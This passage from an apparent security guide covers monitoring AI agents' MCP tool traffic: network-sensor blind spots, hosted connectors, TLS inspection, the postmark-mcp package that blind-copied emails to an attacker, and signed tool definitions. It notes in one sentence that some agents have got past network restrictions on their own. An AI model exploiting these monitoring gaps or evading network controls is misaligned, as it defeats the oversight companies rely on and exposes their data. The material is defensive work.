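4. **How did the address get into the settings?** The employee may remember adding it. If not, the analyst looks for a recent change to the agent's configuration and for the project or package that made it.
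5. **Has anyone else connected?** A search of the DNS and gateway logs for the same name shows which other machines may need new tokens.

Without TLS inspection, the analyst can't answer the second question from network traffic. It is then safer to assume the agent sent whatever token its settings contain for that server.

Local knowledge helps most with the third and fourth questions. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* also describes a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, who found that knowledge of the particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. The server's internal owner, listed in the inventory, may quickly recognise a vendor's new address, but the analyst should still confirm it with the vendor.

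When closing the alert, the analyst records whether the server was spoofed, legitimate but unapproved, approved but reached by the wrong route, or not a tool server, and notes the evidence. After a few months, the company can use these records to replace the invented rates in the worked example with its own.

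## Tool traffic that network monitoring cannot see or judge

A company can use its records of past alerts to estimate how often its monitor is wrong about the calls it observes. These records omit calls that never reach a sensor and rarely include calls to approved servers, which usually raise no alert. Collecting more data from the same sensors solves neither problem. The company needs a control in the agent's client, in the AI provider's settings or at the tool server to cover the unseen calls. Someone also has to check each approved server's code and what it does with the data.

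### Local servers and unmanaged devices

When an agent uses a local server over stdio, a network sensor can record only the connections that the server opens. A server that reads files and returns their text to the agent doesn't need to open any. If an attacker replaced it with a version that returned false figures or changed the files, its messages to and from the agent would still stay on the machine.

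The only log may also be on the user's machine. According to Anthropic, local servers in Claude Desktop can log only to a folder on the user's computer, and users have to share the files by hand. To collect the logs in one place, a company needs its own software on each machine. An attacker has no reason to make a malicious server log what it is doing.

A client-side allowlist gives better protection. The company lists the local commands and remote addresses that an agent may use, and stores the list in client settings that users can't edit. The client refuses an unlisted server before starting it. This works on any network and without decryption. Like a hook, the list protects only the clients that have it. An entry can also be too broad. One that permits `npx example-orders`, which downloads and runs an npm package, permits whatever code npm delivers under that name. The entry should therefore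 include the version and code hash from the inventory, if the client can check them.

The office's sensors miss traffic from a laptop on a home connection. The company can install software that sends the laptop's traffic through its gateway from anywhere, but it usually can't do this on an employee's own phone or computer. The company can also make its own tool servers refuse logins from unmanaged devices, which protects the data on those servers but not a customer list that an employee has already copied into a personal agent. Some agents have also got past network restrictions on their own, so a gateway log that shows no outside connections doesn't prove that an agent made none.

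### Tool calls from an AI provider's cloud

An agent on a managed laptop can call a remote tool server without the laptop contacting that server. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Anthropic's cloud connects to the tool servers, called connectors, that someone has added to a Claude account. It does so for the Claude website and mobile apps, and also for Claude Desktop and Cowork, which run on the user's computer.

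OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to send requests to its models, works the same way. The developer's program includes the tool server's address in the request, and OpenAI's system then retrieves the server's list of tools and calls them. ChatGPT's plugins and connectors also make their requests from OpenAI's network, and OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the IP addresses they use.

| Agent and server | Where the tool call comes from | What the company's network records |
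|---|---|---|
| Claude website, Claude Desktop, Cowork or mobile app with a remote connector | Anthropic's cloud | A connection to Anthropic |
| Claude Desktop with a local server | The user's machine | Only the connections that the server opens |
| Claude Code with a remote server | The user's machine | A connection to the tool server |
| ChatGPT with a plugin or connector | OpenAI's cloud | A connection to OpenAI |
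| A company's own program with a remote server in its Responses API request | OpenAI's cloud | A connection to OpenAI |

If an employee adds the look-alike server at tools.exarnple.com to Claude as a connector, Anthropic's cloud makes the agent's calls to it. The company's DNS log and the TLS handshake contain only Anthropic's names, so the company can't check the tool server's name, address or certificate. Its gateway receives no MCP request either. A company that puts Anthropic on its allowlist therefore lets these agents reach almost any public tool server. However, someone who tampers with the company's DNS resolver can't redirect these calls, because Anthropic's cloud doesn't use that resolver.

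With TLS inspection, the company can still find the tool server's address in a Responses API request. The relevant part could look like this:

```json
{
  "input": "Find A. Moreno's orders from this year.",
  "tools": [{
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "orders",
    "server_url": "https://tools.exarnple.com/mcp",
    "authorization": "<access-token>",
    "require_approval": "never"
  }]
}
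```

Rules that look for MCP traffic would probably miss this request because it goes to OpenAI's own API, so it doesn't need the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header and its URL doesn't contain "mcp". The gateway needs a separate rule that checks the value of `server_url` against the allowlist. The rule should search the whole request body, since the program may put a long `input` before the list of tools. It probably won't help with connectors in Claude or ChatGPT, because the user's account already stores the server's address, so later messages don't need to repeat it.

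A company that writes its own program can have it check the server's address before sending the request. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with a remote server. Its replies include each tool call's arguments and the server's output, which the program can log. These controls depend on the developer, who can turn approval off with `never`, as in the example. OpenAI doesn't verify the remote servers.

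For Claude and ChatGPT, the main control is in the company's account settings. On Claude's Team plan, only account owners can add connectors, and on the Enterprise plan they can let others add them too. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a similar arrangement, in which an administrator adds a custom MCP app and each user then links an account to it. The company can compare the connectors in its settings with its inventory and check their domains and certificates, as it would for names in a DNS log.

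Employees can avoid these settings by using a personal account, because individual Claude users can add connectors themselves. An owner can also be deceived into adding a spoofed server, which is then available to the whole organisation. The damage is greater if the connector uses a fixed API key, which Claude sends with every request. If the owner enters the genuine vendor's key, the attacker receives a credential that all the connector's users share.

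A connector's displayed name doesn't reliably show who runs it. Claude usually labels a connector added by address "Custom", but it shows a known service's name and branding if the address is on a domain that matches an entry in Anthropic's directory. Anthropic's example is a customer's workspace on the automation service Workato. If a service in the directory lets anyone create a server under its domain, an attacker's server there might appear under the service's name. The owner should check the full address before adding the connector.

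Removing a bad connector doesn't necessarily end the attacker's access. When a user disconnects a server, Anthropic deletes its copy of the access token, but the service that issued the token may still accept it until it expires. Ending access before then requires revoking the token at that service.

If the company runs the tool server itself, it can see calls from hosted agents as they arrive, but they all come from the provider's addresses. OpenAI warns that its address ranges don't identify a particular user or workspace, and Anthropic doesn't forward users' IP addresses or identities. A firewall rule that admits OpenAI's addresses could therefore admit calls from another company's ChatGPT users, so the server still needs a login.

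Hosted agents can also reach private servers through OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*. A company using the tunnel runs `tunnel-client`, and a sensor at the company's internet connection would probably record only that program's connection to OpenAI. An administrator has to grant permission to create or run a tunnel, but the permission belongs to an OpenAI organisation account, and a developer may be able to use an account the company doesn't control. Searching managed machines for `tunnel-client` could reveal such a tunnel.

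### The costs of TLS inspection

Companies have reasons to exempt some connections from inspection, including those to AI providers. OpenAI advises customers to turn off inspection for all its public domains if possible, because inspection can cause certificate errors and disrupt the ChatGPT app. In the Responses API example, following this advice would remove the only readable copy of the tool server's address from the network. The company could instead exempt only the domains the app needs and keep inspecting `api.openai.com`, as long as its own programs accept the gateway's certificate.

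Other exemptions protect employees' privacy, because a gateway that decrypts everything also decrypts their private email, bank accounts and medical appointments. Conversations with an agent can be just as personal. Depending on the country, the company may also need a legal basis for inspection or an agreement with staff representatives. The company can exempt banking and health sites by category, but then relies on the gateway vendor to classify sites correctly.

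Inspection also gives attackers a new target. The company's machines accept any certificate signed by the gateway's private authority, so someone who steals that authority's key could impersonate almost any website to them. The gateway handles access tokens in plain text, so an intruder there could collect credentials for every tool whose traffic the gateway decrypts, whereas a spoofed server typically receives the credentials for one service.

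A company can block an unlisted server name without inspection, unless Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. Inspection is most useful after a leak, when the company has to decide which credentials to revoke and whom to inform.

A company can run agents on separate machines or in containers and decrypt only their traffic. If nobody uses those machines for personal browsing, it reads much less private information. It can also log the destination, method and tool name but discard tokens and arguments. The logs are then less useful to a thief, but they also contain less evidence of what an agent leaked. A company whose developers run agents on their everyday laptops can't separate the traffic so easily, and has to choose between decrypting some of their private browsing and relying mostly on server names.

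### The postmark-mcp case

Even with full inspection, a malicious request may look like ordinary use of an approved service. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported this problem in `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an address at giftshop.club. Koi, which sells software that detects such changes, described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

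The package was spoofed from its first version, although the early versions worked as users expected. According to Koi, the attacker copied the code of Postmark's MCP server from GitHub, added the malicious line and published the result on npm under the same name. Postmark said that it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm, which explains why the name was still available. Its email service was unaffected.

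Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, from which one can trace an email's route:

1. The agent passes the recipient, subject and text to the local server over stdio. Nothing crosses the network.
2. The server adds the attacker's address in the `Bcc` field and sends the email to Postmark through Postmark's own client library.
3. Postmark delivers the email to the recipient and the blind copy to the attacker. Both leave from Postmark's systems, not the company's network.

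Postmark's *Email API* gives the destination of the second step as `api.postmarkapp.com`. The company's network would have recorded the same name if the Postmark server had been genuine, and any company using Postmark would have had to allow it. Snyk advised users to block outgoing connections to giftshop.club, but this would not have stopped the blind copies, because the company's machines never contacted that domain to send them.

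Traffic volume would not have revealed the blind copies either, because the extra field adds about 27 bytes to a request, less than the difference in size between two ordinary emails. With TLS inspection, a gateway could have read the `Bcc` field and reported addresses outside the company, but only if someone had already written a rule for Postmark's API. That rule would also have flagged legitimate blind copies to customers. ShieldNet's classifier might have detected that the user never asked for a copy, since its input includes both the conversation and the decrypted requests, but nobody appears to have tested it on this case.

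The best record of which messages leaked was probably at Postmark. Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs, where the attacker's address would appear as a recipient of each copied message. Koi wrote that the server copied every email, but in Snyk's copy of the code only the `sendEmail` tool adds the blind copy. The separate tool for sending emails from a template does not. Companies often use templates for password resets and invoices, so some of the most sensitive messages may not have been copied.

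Koi acknowledges that its figures for the damage are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. Some downloads may also have been tests or repeated installations, so the number of victims could be much lower.

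Snyk dates the package's first version to September 15, 2025, and ThaiCERT dates the malicious one to September 17. These dates don't support Koi's suggestion that the attacker built up trust over a long period. The package was gone from npm by September 25, so its newest version was malicious for most of the time the package was online, and a careful code review before approval would often have found the extra line. Removing the package from npm did not stop the copies already installed.

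The server's own version number did not help detect the update. Version 1.0.18 gives clients the version number 1.0.0, and its package file lists 1.0.14. An inventory should therefore take the version from the package registry, not from the server.

### Verified names and server authentication

A package registry could prevent some impersonation by verifying publishers' names, for example by requiring proof that a publisher controls postmarkapp.com before accepting a server under that name. If clients accepted only verified names, an attacker could not have published as Postmark without taking over its domain or account. But, as with certificates, an attacker who owns exarnple.com could verify that name too. Users can also bypass the check by installing a package from another source. Vendors can reduce the risk by registering their product names in public package libraries before an impostor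 does.

Server authentication helps only when the tool server is remote. Certificate checks would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because it ran locally and the remote machine it contacted really was Postmark's. A remote server that has turned malicious also passes the check, because it still has the correct key.

Companies should also check which side of a connection a product authenticates. OpenAI recommends mutual TLS for plugins so that a tool server can confirm its client is ChatGPT, but the client's certificate doesn't confirm who runs the server.

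### Signed tool definitions

A tool definition is the information a server gives an agent about a tool, such as its name, description and inputs. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that tool providers sign these definitions. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) also adds a version number and a list of the permissions that the tool needs. The client then checks each definition as follows:

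1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the user has approved an earlier version, it asks again before using the new one.
4. If the version number is unchanged, it compares a hash of the definition with the stored hash and asks again if they differ.
5. After approval, it stores the version, hash and permissions for the next check.

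ETDI could have exposed `postmark-mcp` as an imitation if Postmark had signed its tools and clients had known its public key, because the attacker could not have produced Postmark's signature. But if clients had no key for Postmark, the attacker could have signed the tools under another name, and a user who recognised only the package name might still have approved them. The protection therefore depends on a trustworthy way to distribute keys.

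ETDI would probably not have detected the blind copy. The new line in the server's code left the tool's name, description and inputs unchanged, so the definition's hash would have stayed the same. Bhatt and colleagues allow the definition to include a hash of the technical description of the API behind the tool, so that changing that description requires a new version, but Postmark's API hadn't changed. The provider also supplies that hash, so a malicious provider can leave it unchanged.

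The same weakness affects Bhatt and colleagues' own example, in which the provider of a wallpaper tool later makes it search the user's documents and upload financial files. The provider doesn't have to mention this change in the tool's definition. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that checks each tool call against the user's permissions and circumstances. If the engine ran in the host, it would check the call before the email server added the blind copy, so it would miss the copy.

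A client could compare hashes of the code as well as the definition, which would detect the new line. But this check would also flag every harmless update, and someone would have to read each change to tell whether it was harmless. `postmark-mcp` reached its sixteenth release within about two days, so a user asked to approve every release might soon have stopped reading the changes.

### Thirteen products and 49 attacks

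*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 products and research tools that might stop them. It sorts the attacks into six layers by where a defence can first prevent them. For each layer, the table shows the largest share of attacks that any single defence covers.

| Layer | Largest share covered | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
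| Host application | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP |
| Tool server | 50% | MCP-Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues credit only one of the 13 defences, Lasso Security's proxy MCP-Gateway, with covering either interception or "DNS rebinding". They use "rebinding" to mean pointing an existing server name or identifier to a different endpoint, for example by altering configuration or tampering with DNS records, rather than the browser attack described earlier. Several other defences cover look-alike package names, which they can check without observing network traffic.

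The percentages are based on the defences' design. Rostamzadeh and colleagues count an attack as covered if a defence is in a position to detect, block or limit it under common assumptions, and they did not run the attacks against the products. They also report 0% at the network layer for every defence except MCP-Gateway in their text, but 25% each for MCP-Guard and AIM-MCP in their summary table. Their selection leaves out other products that could apply, such as Cloudflare's gateway, so one match among 13 doesn't mean that only one product on the market can help.

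A single check isn't enough to catch attacks that begin after a tool is approved. A registry can examine a tool's description when the publisher submits it, but harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs, so the host has to provide a second check. With `postmark-mcp`, even the host had little to examine. The server added a blind copy after it received the call, and its reply contained only the message's identifier, the intended recipient and the subject.

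A company can test a product's claimed coverage on its own network. It could test for interception and tampered records by changing the DNS record of a harmless test server to point to another machine it controls, then checking whether the product blocks the agent's next call. It could test for an approved server that changes its behaviour by making its own email tool send blind copies to a test mailbox, then checking whether anyone notices.
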